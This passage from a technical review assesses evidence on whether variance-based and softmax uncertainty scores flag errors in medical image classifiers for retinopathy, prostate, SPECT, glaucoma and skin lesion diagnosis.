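Leibig and colleagues also chose referrals by the ordinary softmax probability, running the same networks once with dropout off. The gains were smaller than with dropout variance. For detecting any retinopathy, referring up to about 30% of cases this way was worse than referring cases at random. Two other results weaken this evidence for dropout variance. The softmax probability did work for choosing referrals in another network they tested, a high-scoring entry from a public competition. And when they replaced the standard deviation with the entropy of the averaged probability, referral worked about as well.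 For a yes/no diagnosis, that entropy depends only on how close the average is to 50%, so much of the benefit may come from averaging 100 passes rather than from the spread between them.

#### Which photographs had high variance

The photographs with the highest uncertainty were mostly near the line between healthy and diseased. Most were grade 0 or 1 when the task was to detect any retinopathy, and grade 1 or 2 when it was to detect moderate or worse retinopathy. Leibig and colleagues also found that patients with one healthy and one diseased eye accounted for nearly 20% of the photographs with a standard deviation above 0.2, but only about 8% of the rest, even though the network processed one eye at a time. This supports the claim that variance is high on ambiguous images.

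The evidence on unfamiliar images is weaker. Leibig and colleagues gave the networks 49,101 ordinary photographs of objects and animals. Average uncertainty was higher on these than on retinal photographs, but the two sets of values overlapped, so uncertainty alone could not reliably identify the unsuitable images. The Messidor photographs, from a collection outside the training data, had the lowest average uncertainty. A separate network trained to compress and reconstruct retinal feature vectors did much better, because it reconstructed those of ordinary photographs badly.

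Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different source of randomness. Many networks rescale their internal values using averages over a batch of training images. Lim and colleagues drew these averages at random for each of 12 passes and rotated the photograph between passes. They trained the network on images from Singapore's national retinopathy screening programme and tested it on later images from that programme and on a public competition set from a mainly Caucasian population. In both test sets, wrong predictions were more uncertain than right ones, and excluding the most uncertain few per cent of cases improved performance on the rest. The network was also more uncertain on the unfamiliar population, as the argument predicts. Here too, the entropy of the ordinary network's output was higher on wrong predictions.

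Outside imaging, dropout variance can also separate more accurate predictions from less accurate ones. *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* reports an accuracy of 87% when the standard deviation between passes was below 1.5 percentage points, and 67% when it was above 4.5. The 67% figure comes from only 21 people, and the variance closely followed the predicted probability. For example, no prediction between 30% and 40% had low uncertainty.

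### A Gaussian process on retinal features

Toledo-Cortés and colleagues test variance from an output layer more directly with a hybrid system. Its feature vectors come from Inception-V3, an image network that they trained to recognise referable retinopathy in EyePACS. For comparison, they trained a conventional output of two neural layers on the same features, so any difference between the two systems comes from the last stage.

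| Test collection | Output | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | Neural baseline | 0.921 | 0.850 | 0.955 |
| EyePACS | Gaussian process | 0.932 | 0.917 | 0.977 |
| Messidor-2 | Neural baseline | 0.737 | 0.858 | 0.875 |
| Messidor-2 | Gaussian process, with a variance rule | 0.724 | 0.863 | 0.879 |

Sensitivity is the share of referable eyes that the system detects, and specificity is the share of non-referable eyes that it correctly clears.

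On EyePACS, the standard deviation was higher for false negatives than for true negatives, and higher for false positives than for true positives. The difference was especially visible for false negatives, which Toledo-Cortés and colleagues call the most dangerous mistake.

The formula for a Gaussian process layer suggests a reason for this, although they don't give it. When a photograph resembles no training image, the predicted grade reverts to 0 in the plain version of the method, or to the average training grade, about 0.7 here, in a version that centres the grades first. Both are below the 1.5 threshold for referable disease. The layer will therefore classify a very unfamiliar eye as "not referable", with close to the highest possible standard deviation. A typical healthy eye would get the same verdict, so only the variance would show that the training data contained almost nothing similar.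 This is probably the best argument for using variance from an output layer, provided that unfamiliar eyes have unfamiliar feature vectors.

#### Missing grades in the test set

The EyePACS test is easier than it looks because its partition had no photographs of grade 2 or 3. It had 7,407 of grade 0, 689 of grade 1 and 694 of grade 4, so every referable eye in the test had the most advanced form of the disease. In the training set, grade 2 made up about 80% of the referable photographs.

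The missing grades include the borderline referable cases, where a clinic would most want a warning. To miss a grade 4 eye, the layer has to predict a grade at least 2.5 too low, and a variance that catches such large errors might not catch a grade 2 eye with a prediction of 1.4. The AUC of 0.977 also leaves out the missing grades, since it measures how well the system separates little or no disease from proliferative disease. The most encouraging result is based on only about 47 photographs, the number of false negatives implied by the reported sensitivity.

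#### Rare grades in the training set

Severe cases were rare in training, with 1,220 photographs of grade 4 and 37,209 of grade 0. A Gaussian process layer has a higher variance where training images are sparse, so grade 4 eyes could have a high variance whether or not the layer grades them correctly. In this test, every false negative is a grade 4 eye and every true negative is a grade 0 or 1 eye. The higher variance on false negatives could therefore reflect the rarity of the disease stage instead of the error. This explanation is inferred from the counts, and Toledo-Cortés and colleagues did not test it. Comparing the variance of missed and detected grade 4 eyes would help settle this.

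Rarity can't easily explain the false positives, though. The standard deviation was higher on them than on the true positives, even though the false positives are grade 0 and 1 eyes and the true positives are all grade 4. If the standard deviation depended only on how common each grade was, it should have been lower on the false positives. The specificity implies about 670 false positives, which makes them the better evidence in this study that variance is related to error.

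#### Acting on the variance in Messidor-2

Toledo-Cortés and colleagues changed negative predictions on Messidor-2 to positive whenever the standard deviation was above 0.84, a threshold they chose from their EyePACS test results. Messidor-2 has 380 referable and 1,368 non-referable photographs.

This rule can only add positive predictions, so it can raise sensitivity but never lower it. Even with it, the Gaussian process detected about 275 of the 380 referable eyes, while the neural baseline detected about 280 without one. The Gaussian process gave slightly fewer false alarms, about 188 against 194. Toledo-Cortés and colleagues give no results without the rule, so it's unclear how many missed eyes the variance recovered. The roughly 105 referable eyes that the Gaussian process still missed must each have had a standard deviation of 0.84 or less.

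A lower threshold might have caught more of the errors but also raised more false alarms. Still, the result shows that a threshold chosen on one collection can leave many errors unflagged on another.

### Variance and the size of the error

On an ordered scale, a useful variance should be higher for large errors than for small ones. Toledo-Cortés and colleagues tested this in 2021 with their density-matrix system for prostate slides, using 141 cases for training, 48 for validation and 46 for testing. The predicted variance was low for correctly graded slides and rose with the distance between the predicted and recorded Gleason scores.

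This is encouraging, because the wider distributions appeared on misgraded slides even though the training loss pushes the variance down.

The sample is very small, however. Averaged over ten runs, the density-matrix system chose the right score for 56.7% of slides, or about 26 of the 46. The best neural classifier reached 55.0%. The system's advantage was clearer in mean absolute error, which was 0.73 against the classifier's 0.82. These figures imply that the system gave about 20 slides the wrong score, by an average of 1.7 points. If those 20 slides are grouped by the size of the error, some groups can contain only a few. Even if the variance had ranked the slides perfectly, pathologists would have had to read about 43% of them to catch every mistake.

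Some of the slide-level variance may also reflect mixed tissue instead of doubt about individual patches. If mixed slides are harder to grade, as they may well be, the variance would still be a useful flag. But because it would be flagging mixed tissue, it might miss a slide on which the system made the same mistake in every patch.

The learned variance in DR|GRADUATE gave a similar result for retinopathy. Araújo and colleagues measured agreement with the recorded grades by quadratic-weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 in five collections and was high among images with low predicted uncertainty. Poor-quality images generally had higher uncertainty, which is useful because a doctor or photographer could retake them.

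### Output-layer and dropout variance on the same scans

*Uncertainty Quantification in Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Laves, Ihler and Ortmaier, 2019) compared the two kinds of variance directly. Its networks were trained to distinguish four retinal conditions using a dataset of 84,484 optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. One design's output layer predicted a mean and a variance, then sampled its answer from that distribution. The other two designs used dropout with 100 passes, one applying it just before the last layer and the other throughout the network.

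| Source of variance | Mean uncertainty on errors, relative to correct predictions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the output layer | 4.6 times higher | 0.94 |
| Dropout throughout the network | 6.0 times higher | 0.93 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 8.7 times higher | 0.96 |

The F1 score combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that were right. The ordinary network scored 0.95. The ratios range from 4.6 to 8.1 in the abstract, but the highest is 8.7 in the results section, so one of those two maximums is presumably a mistake.

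The differences are large in all three designs, but a ratio of averages is weak evidence that variance can usefully flag errors, because a few errors with extreme values can raise the average while other errors have almost no uncertainty. The output-layer variance had the smallest ratio, possibly because the training loss in this design pulled the predicted distribution towards a standard normal, with a variance of 1, on every scan. That would tend to make the variances of right and wrong predictions more similar.

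### Disagreement between two biased ensembles

*Automated identification of uncertain cases in deep learning-based classification of dopamine transporter SPECT* (Budenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement instead of variance to flag uncertain cases. SPECT is a scan that uses a radioactive tracer, which in this case shows dopamine transporters in the brain. Loss of these transporters is a sign of Parkinson's disease and related conditions.

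Budenkotte and colleagues use a vote of five networks to classify a scan as normal or reduced. Two further ensembles of five then classify the same scan. They trained one to miss as few reduced scans as possible and the other to give as few false alarms as possible. The two ensembles should agree on a clear scan despite their opposite biases. On a borderline scan, the first should classify it as reduced and the second as normal, and the system flags the scan when this happens.

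| Test set | Scans | Errors | Scans flagged | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training scans | 490 | 10 | 4.3% | 9 (90%) |
| Outside collection | 645 | 13 | 6.5% | 12 (92.3%) |
| Same hospital, different type of camera | 640 | 38 | 3.9% | 20 (52.6%) |

In the first set, accuracy was 98.0% on all scans and 99.8% on the unflagged ones. A doctor would have had to read only the 21 flagged scans to find nine of the ten errors. This is about the strongest evidence there is for flagging. The flags also matched human doubt fairly well. The system flagged 15 of the 38 scans on which repeated readings by three doctors had disagreed, and only 6 of the other 452.

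The third set is less reassuring because the error rate was about three times as high as in the first set, but the system flagged a slightly smaller share of scans. Of the 25 or so scans it flagged, 20 were errors, but it missed the other 18 of the network's 38 errors. A clinic watching only the number of flags would have had no sign that the network was performing worse on the new camera.

Budenkotte and colleagues compared their flag with three others, each set to mark the same number of scans. The other three caught 40% to 80% of the errors in the first set. That set had only ten errors, and the best of the three differed from the new system by one scan. None of the three used variance. The dropout version averaged its outputs and flagged scans whose average was near a cut-off of 0.5. The study is therefore stronger evidence for automatic flagging than for using variance to do it.

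### Replications and newer tests

*Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues, 2022) repeated the referral experiment with nine methods, including dropout and deep ensembles, on photographs from a Finnish hospital as well as public collections. Its main uncertainty score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, which ranks images in the same order as total variance for a yes/no diagnosis.

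With dropout, the AUC for referable disease changed as follows:

| Training images | Test images | All cases | 30% referred | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | EyePACS | 0.957 | 0.973 | 0.984 |
| EyePACS | Messidor-2 | 0.969 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| Finnish hospital | Finnish hospital | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| EyePACS | APTOS (India) | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.862 |

The first three rows support Leibig and colleagues, and the Finnish row extends the finding to ordinary hospital data. On the Indian photographs, every method trained on EyePACS did worse as it referred more cases. Jaskari and colleagues suggest that differences in grading conventions between countries may partly explain such failures. Their results also differ from those of Leibig and colleagues in that an ordinary network without any sampling improved from 0.950 to 0.974 on EyePACS when it referred half the cases. Jaskari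 and colleagues attribute this improvement to strong regularisation (training penalties that discourage extreme weights).

The results for all five grades depended heavily on which uncertainty score was used. On the Finnish photographs, referring half the cases by entropy lowered the dropout network's quadratic-weighted kappa from 0.803 to 0.721. Jaskari and colleagues then derived a new score from kappa that accounted for the distance between grades, and referral by this score raised the kappa to 0.886. The ranking reversed for the network trained on EyePACS and tested on the Indian photographs, where entropy raised the kappa from 0.830 to 0.959 and the new score lowered it to 0.514. Some of this difference may come from the measure, since kappa depends on which grades remain after referral as well as on how many errors remain. Even so, a clinic couldn't have used the results from one collection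 to choose the better score for the other.

*Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* (Akram, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) presents its dropout results as evidence of useful uncertainty estimates. But it reports an accuracy of 98.2% with all the data retained and 93.7% with half retained, so accuracy fell when it should have risen. The figures also can't describe a single test set. On 1,000 photographs, 98.2% accuracy means 18 errors, but 93.7% accuracy on 500 of them would mean about 31. These results are hard to treat as evidence for or against the claim that variance warns of error.

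Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, provide a much more useful test, because they report error-detection AUROC. CUPID is a small module that they attach to an already trained classifier. One branch learns a variance, much as a learned variance head does. The other changes the classifier's internal features as much as it can while trying to keep the prediction the same, and the remaining change in the prediction serves as an estimate of model uncertainty. The results were:

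| Uncertainty score | AUROC, glaucoma images | AUROC, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| CUPID, learned variance | 0.870 | 0.769 |
| CUPID, response to changed features | 0.769 | 0.855 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.768 | 0.829 |

On the glaucoma images, the learned variance gave a substantial signal of error and was clearly better than dropout. Its area under the risk–coverage curve was also lower, at 0.018 against 0.027. But on skin lesions, the learned variance did worse than dropout, and the other branch of the module did best. Xu and Fan suggest that different kinds of uncertainty dominate in the two datasets. If so, a hospital would need labelled errors from its own images to find out which score to trust.

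One of the competing scores had an AUROC of 0.503 on the glaucoma images, no better than chance. The comparison also didn't include the ordinary softmax probability, which had the best error-detection AUROC on clean images in *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* (2026).

### Which studies measured output-layer variance

Only some of the uncertainty scores in these studies are variances from an output layer:

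| Study | Source of the uncertainty | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Toledo-Cortés and colleagues, retina | Output layer | Distributions for right and wrong predictions |
| Toledo-Cortés and colleagues, prostate | Output layer, combined over patches | Variance by size of error |
| Araújo and colleagues | Output layer | Agreement with graders at low uncertainty |
| Laves and colleagues | Output layer in one design, dropout in two | Ratio of averages |
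| Xu and Fan | Learned variance from an added module; dropout for comparison | Error-detection AUROC |
| Leibig and colleagues | Dropout | Referral curves |
| Lim and colleagues | Random batch averages and rotations | Distributions and referral curves |
| Jaskari and colleagues | Averaged probabilities from several methods | Performance after referral |
| Budenkotte and colleagues | Disagreement between two ensembles | Share of errors flagged |

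The studies make it likely that wrong predictions have higher uncertainty on average than correct ones, at least when the test images resemble the training images. This held for several diseases and quite different ways of computing uncertainty, so it is unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

The evidence for output-layer variance specifically is weaker. The strongest referral results come from dropout on tens of thousands of photographs, and they may not carry over. The output-layer studies mostly compare averages or distributions, sometimes for only a few dozen errors. Leibig and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process to the last-layer features of their own networks, much like the later hybrid. It diagnosed retinopathy about as well as dropout did on the full test set, but its uncertainty was less useful at every level of referral. They suspected this was partly because they had used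 a crude approximation after a better one failed to run, so a well-fitted Gaussian process might do better. In Xu and Fan's work, a learned variance beat dropout on glaucoma but not on skin lesions.

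## The case that the predicted probability already carries the warning

An ordinary classifier outputs its maximum softmax probability without extra computation, so a variance is worth computing only if it reveals errors that this probability does not. For a yes/no diagnosis, the total variance of the label can't reveal any such errors.

### The variance of a yes/no label

For a yes/no label with a probability p of disease, the variance is p(1 − p), or ¼ − (p − ½)², so it depends only on how far p is from 50%. The same is true of the maximum softmax probability and of entropy:

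| Probability of disease | Variance | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 3% or 97% | 0.03 | 97% | 0.13 |

All three scores rank the photographs in the same order, from most to least uncertain. A clinic that can refer 200 photographs will refer the same 200 whichever score it uses, and the error-detection AUROC and the risk–coverage curve will also be the same.

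The results of Jaeger and colleagues on CAMELYON, a dataset of tissue patches with or without tumour, show this in practice. Maximum softmax probability and entropy had the same area under the risk–coverage curve, 0.0101 on images like those in training and 0.143 on images that differed from them. When they averaged the probabilities over 50 dropout passes, the area was again the same for both scores, at 0.0069 on the first group of images and 0.151 on the second.

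### Where the equivalence breaks

The argument assumes that the model predicts disease whenever p is above 50%. Screening programmes often use a lower threshold, because missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm. With a threshold of 20%, and assuming that the probabilities are accurate:

| Probability of disease | Prediction | Chance that the prediction is wrong | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
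| 5% | Healthy | 5% | 0.05 |
| 19% | Healthy | 19% | 0.15 |
| 21% | Diseased | 79% | 0.17 |
| 50% | Diseased | 50% | 0.25 |

The variance is highest at 50%, but the prediction most likely to be wrong is the one at 21%. Maximum softmax probability has the same problem, since it is 79% for that photograph. The probability of the predicted class works because it is low for that photograph, at 21%. Bernhardt and colleagues used it as their softmax baseline and left an entropy score out of their two yes/no tasks because the threshold wasn't 50%.

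With more than two unordered classes, one can treat each class as a yes-or-no question and add up the variances. The total is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 0.50 for a prediction of 50%, 50% and 0%, and 0.60 for a prediction of 55%, 22.5% and 22.5%. By this measure the second prediction is more doubtful, even though, if the probabilities are accurate, it is wrong 45% of the time and the first is wrong 50% of the time.

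When the probabilities are accurate, the chance of error is 1 minus the probability of the predicted class, and no other score computed from the same probabilities can rank errors better. A variance can therefore help only if the probabilities are inaccurate in a way it corrects, or if it uses information they leave out.

The variance between repeated passes does use other information, but the average probability limits how large it can be. If the average probability of disease is m, the standard deviation between passes can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), which is 50 percentage points when m is 50% and 14 when m is 2%. So the spread will tend to follow the probability even if the two measure different things. On CAMELYON, Jaeger and colleagues also tested mutual information, the entropy-based counterpart of the variance between passes. It did slightly worse than the averaged probability, with areas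 of 0.0074 and 0.164.

### The comparison missing from the Gaussian process study

The standard deviation from a Gaussian process layer is not a function of the predicted grade either, so it could in principle add information. Toledo-Cortés and colleagues showed that it was higher on wrong predictions than on right ones. They didn't compare it with the simplest alternative, the distance between the predicted grade and the 1.5 threshold for referable disease. We can tell from that distance alone that a prediction of 1.4 is more doubtful than one of 0.2.

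Three invented photographs show how the two scores can differ:

| Photograph | Predicted grade | Standard deviation | Distance from 1.5 | Chance of a grade above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Mild and familiar | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2% |

The mild and familiar photograph has about the same standard deviation as the borderline one and about the same distance as the unfamiliar one. Neither measure alone separates all three, but the distance divided by the standard deviation does. Distance alone would do nearly as well as this combined score if most errors are borderline, but the standard deviation would be worth adding if many errors are on unfamiliar eyes.

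The published result doesn't settle which is the case, because the standard deviation may also rise near the threshold. The network first learned to separate referable from non-referable eyes, so the two groups probably form separate clusters of feature vectors with few training images in between. Predicted grades near 1.5 would come from that gap, where a Gaussian process layer has a higher variance. Wrong predictions could then have a higher standard deviation simply because they are closer to the threshold. This is an inference from the design. Computing the error-detection AUROC of the standard deviation, the distance from the threshold and their ratio on the same test photographs would test it, and Toledo-Cortés and colleagues have made their code public.

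They used their neural baseline only to compare diagnostic accuracy, though it could also have supplied a probability for comparison. They also did not compare their variance rule on Messidor-2 with a lower referral threshold that changes the same number of predictions.

### Nine scores on six medical datasets

Bernhardt and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a larger scale. They tested nine scores:

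| Score | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | Probability of the predicted class |
| DOCTOR | Sum of the squared class probabilities |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Probabilities averaged over 10 passes |
| Laplace approximation | Uncertainty in the last layer's weights |
| SWAG | Probabilities averaged over 10 sets of weights, sampled from around those that training passed through |
| Deep ensemble | Probabilities averaged over three networks |
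| DUQ | Distance from the feature vector to the centre of each class |
| TrustScore | Distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class, compared with the nearest of any other class |
| ConfidNet | An extra network that estimates the probability given to the true class |

DOCTOR ranks images in the same order as the total variance described above, because both rise as the sum of squared probabilities falls. The benchmark therefore directly tests variance computed from softmax probabilities.

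Three of the datasets consist of images of 28 by 28 pixels. One has patches of colon tissue in nine classes, another has kidney cells in eight, and the third has CT slices of abdominal organs in eleven. The other three datasets are chest X-rays with or without signs of pneumonia, breast ultrasound scans (normal, benign or malignant) and EyePACS photographs with or without referable retinopathy. The EyePACS test set has 42,670 images.

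The design is most careful about dropout. Some earlier studies compared a dropout model with a softmax baseline trained without dropout. Training with dropout changes the network, so the two might differ for reasons unrelated to the uncertainty score. Bernhardt and colleagues trained every model with dropout and switched it on at prediction time only for the dropout score. They used the same architecture throughout and repeated the training five times, although SWAG, DUQ and the ensembles had to be trained separately.

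No score beat the softmax baseline consistently across the datasets. The same was true with two other architectures, though those tests left out the three scores that took the most computation to retrain. Ensembles did improve diagnosis. On EyePACS, for example, they raised the AUC for referable disease from 0.899 to 0.918. But they weren't consistently better at ranking the remaining errors.

The error-detection AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, so the scores find errors much better than chance, but they still miss many. Bernhardt and colleagues measured the share of errors missed when the threshold is set to flag 20% of correct predictions, and they describe it as very high for most datasets. As a rough guide, if the scores of correct and incorrect predictions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 means missing about 45% of errors at that threshold.

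The benchmark is only partial evidence about variance from an output layer. The last-layer Laplace approximation is one such design, and it had no consistent advantage. The benchmark doesn't include a Gaussian process layer. It does include DUQ, which similarly measures distance between feature vectors, but Bernhardt and colleagues had trouble training it. On breast ultrasound its accuracy was 56%, against 74% for the baseline, so its results there are weak evidence about distance-based scores in general. For dropout, SWAG and ensembles, Bernhardt and colleagues ranked images by the averaged probability (and, for dropout, also by its entropy), not by the spread between passes. Most of the test images also came from the same sources as the training images, where unfamiliarity should matter least.

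Jaeger and colleagues found much the same in general image classification, with a wider range of unfamiliar images. The plain or dropout-averaged softmax probability was best or close to best on nearly every test, except when images belonged to classes the network had never been trained on. They also found that softmax can look worse than it is because computers usually store probabilities with limited precision. Very confident predictions all round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For one highly accurate network, higher precision raised the error-detection AUROC of softmax from 0.86 to 0.95. Rounding may therefore explain part of some reported improvements over softmax.

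### Why softmax responds to unfamiliar images

These results are surprising because the main argument for distance-based layers is that an ordinary classifier can be extremely confident about an image unlike anything in its training set. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains why this happens less often than one might expect, though it studies the detection of unfamiliar images rather than errors. In the results it reviews, softmax confidence detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, and methods designed for the purpose typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

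Unfamiliar images tend to get lower predicted probabilities partly because a trained network's last features respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains less of this, so its feature vector tends to be shorter, and the raw scores shrink in proportion. With two classes, halving the gap between raw scores from 4 to 2 lowers the predicted probability from 98% to 88%. Unfamiliar images also tend to activate features in unusual combinations, which usually fall nearer the boundaries between classes because training spaces the classes out evenly.

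Pearce and colleagues found that softmax failed mainly when unfamiliar images had final feature vectors that overlapped with those of training images. Images far out in a confident region contributed less to the failures. A Gaussian process output layer corrects overconfidence far from the training data, but it can't correct overlap. Their analysis still suggests that distance-based scores may detect some unfamiliar images that softmax misses. Softmax gives an image low confidence only if it falls near a boundary, whereas a score based on the density of training images can flag it anywhere outside the training clusters.

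### Consistency under small image changes

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a different addition to the probability. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a 2° rotation, a little blur or 10% more brightness. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how little the top probability moves. The method resembles test-time augmentation, and it seems reasonable to distrust a diagnosis that flips after a tiny rotation.

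Over 201 evaluations, consistency detected errors on clean images less well than softmax did in every family of models:

| Models | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on the task | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of last layers | 0.854 | 0.786 |

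Others had trained the frozen networks on everyday photographs, and Kalita and Singh trained only a new last layer for each. The deficit of 0.057 for frozen convolutional networks had a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.073. Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Most of the images were everyday photographs, but on the one dataset of small retinal scans, the AUROC was 0.778 for softmax and 0.693 for consistency.

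#### The redundancy argument

Their explanation starts from the margin, which is the lead of the highest raw score over the second highest. Suppose a scan has raw scores of 3 for "normal" and 1 for "diseased". The margin is 2. A small change to the image flips the prediction only if "diseased" gains at least 2 on "normal", for example by rising 1 while "normal" falls 1. If d is the overall size of the change in the raw scores (the square root of the summed squares), a flip requires

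margin ≤ √2 · d

In the example d is √2, so the two sides are equal and the prediction is just on the point of flipping.

Whether a prediction flips therefore depends on the margin and on how far the scores move. The ordinary output already gives the margin, so flips can add information only if, among images with the same ordinary output, the scores of wrong predictions tend to move further than those of right ones. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting the images into ten groups by margin and using the size of the movement to detect errors within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. On clean images, then, instability mostly reflects a small margin.

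#### The exception for noisy images

Noise can break this pattern by making the network overconfident. On everyday photographs with four types of added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, and consistency had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin. Blur was the most useful change, and a score based on it alone reached 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes when the image is blurred probably depended on the noise. Consistency was also much better than softmax at detecting images deliberately altered to fool the network.

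Combining consistency with confidence helped under noise only when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination to labelled examples of similar noise. Fitting it to other types of noise added 0.067 to the AUROC, while fitting it to other kinds of image damage, such as blur, added 0.002. To benefit, a clinic with a noisy new scanner would need labelled images from that scanner or from one with similar noise.

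#### How far the argument applies to variance

The inequality holds for any change in the raw scores, including changes caused by dropout. A dropout pass can therefore predict a different class from the undisturbed network only if it moves the scores far enough to overcome the margin. The measurement of 0.515 doesn't automatically apply to dropout, because it covers only six specific changes to the image. Dropout might move the scores of wrong predictions further than those of right ones, even though a small rotation doesn't.

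The inequality has little relevance to a Gaussian process layer, whose variance comes from distances between feature vectors, not from flips. But the variance still helps only if it separates right from wrong predictions among images with the same ordinary output. The grouping test would work here too. One could group retinal photographs by how far the predicted grade is from 1.5 and check whether the standard deviation still detects errors within each group.

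Kalita and Singh also found one score that beat softmax on clean images. For the fully trained networks, averaging the probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image gave an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for softmax. As in Leibig and colleagues' dropout experiments, repeated predictions seem to help mostly by producing a better probability.

### What variance adds on an ordered scale

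Defenders of variance can reply that it takes account of the order of retinopathy grades, which the maximum softmax probability ignores. The reply is correct, but how much it matters depends on what counts as an error:

| Prediction | Highest probability | Variance | Probability of referable disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on grade 1, half on grade 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Half on grade 2, half on grade 4 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
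| Half on grade 0, half on grade 3 | 50% | 2.25 | 50% |

If any wrong grade counts as an error, all three predictions are equally likely to be wrong, and variance adds nothing. Variance is a natural score if large errors count for more, because when the probabilities are accurate, it equals the average squared distance between the true grade and the predicted mean. The finding that variance rose with the size of the error on prostate slides is consistent with this use.

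Variance can be misleading when a clinic is deciding whether to send a patient to a specialist. The patient in the second row needs a specialist whichever grade is right, but has a higher variance than the patient in the first row, who is as likely to need one as not. For a warning about this decision, the clinic should look at the probability of referable disease. Referable disease is a yes/no label, so the equivalence above applies.

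### Gains without a softmax baseline

The results for CUPID, the add-on module from March 2026, seem to be more direct evidence against this case, because Xu and Fan report that it detected errors better than every alternative they tested. On glaucoma images, its learned variance had an AUROC of 0.870, against 0.829 for the next best method. On skin lesions, where its other branch did best, CUPID led by only 0.009.

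The alternatives did not include the softmax probability. They were Monte Carlo dropout, a version of dropout that adapts its rate to each image, a Bayesian neural network, an evidential network, a density-based network and a method based on reconstruction error. Four of the six required a different classifier from the one CUPID used, and these classifiers made different errors. The density-based network, for example, diagnosed only 72% of the glaucoma images correctly, against 91% for CUPID's classifier. The better of the two methods that shared CUPID's classifier, adaptive dropout, reached 0.815 on glaucoma, so CUPID's gain on identical predictions was 0.055. That gain is based on about 70 errors in a test set of 770 images.

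A rough calculation suggests that the missing baseline matters. Xu and Fan report an AUC of 0.970 for glaucoma. If the classifier's raw scores for healthy and glaucomatous eyes follow two bell curves of equal width, that AUC implies an accuracy of about 91%, which is what they measured. It also implies that the plain softmax probability would detect errors with an AUROC of about 0.87, the same as CUPID. The real scores may not follow bell curves, so this is only an estimate, but computing the actual figure would require only the probabilities that the classifier already produces.

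## The case that variance is low on the most dangerous errors

Variance and predicted probability can both fail to flag the same error. Suppose a network gives a malignant skin lesion almost the same feature vector as many benign lesions in its training set. A Gaussian process layer gives the image a low variance because its features are close to those of many training images, and a softmax layer gives it a high probability of being benign, so the clinic receives a wrong result with no sign of uncertainty.

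A small example shows how completely the warning can fail. Let the feature vector be a single number, with 50 benign training lesions at 0 and 50 malignant ones at 4. Label the benign lesions −1 and the malignant ones +1, and use a kernel variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and a noise of 0.1:

| New lesion | Position | Predicted score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benign lesion | 0 | −1.00 | 0.002 |
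| Malignant lesion that resembles benign ones | 0.2 | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Lesion midway between the two groups | 2 | 0 | 0.96 |

A clinic that refers the lesions with the highest variance first would refer the midway lesion early and the malignant one very late. A benign lesion that also scored 0.2 would have the same variance as the malignant one, so no rule based only on score and variance could separate them.

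The argument doesn't require such errors to be common. Variance could flag most of a network's errors and still miss the patients whose diseased images the network can't distinguish from healthy ones.

### How a dangerous image comes to look typical

A network may discard the detail that a doctor would rely on, or damage to the image may hide it. Bungert and colleagues show a skin photograph in which extra brightness makes a malignant lesion paler and smoother, like a benign one.

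A network can also learn a shortcut, something that accompanies the disease in the training images without being part of it. Doctors often treat pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, point out that such a network fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients matter most, since they may not yet have a diagnosis or treatment. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) cites earlier evidence that networks for detecting COVID-19 can exploit markers on chest X-rays. Traces of a particular scanner could have the same effect if one hospital supplied most of the diseased cases. If a network relies on the tube, an X-ray with fluid but no tube will have a feature vector similar to those of thousands of healthy patients, so its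 variance should be low.

Variance can also be low on errors involving disease subtypes missing from the training set. Training a network to separate benign from malignant lesions does not require it to learn features that distinguish a new subtype, so even a Gaussian process layer may not flag one. Variance may also be low for patient groups with few training images, because scarcity raises it only if the group's feature vectors differ from those of other patients.

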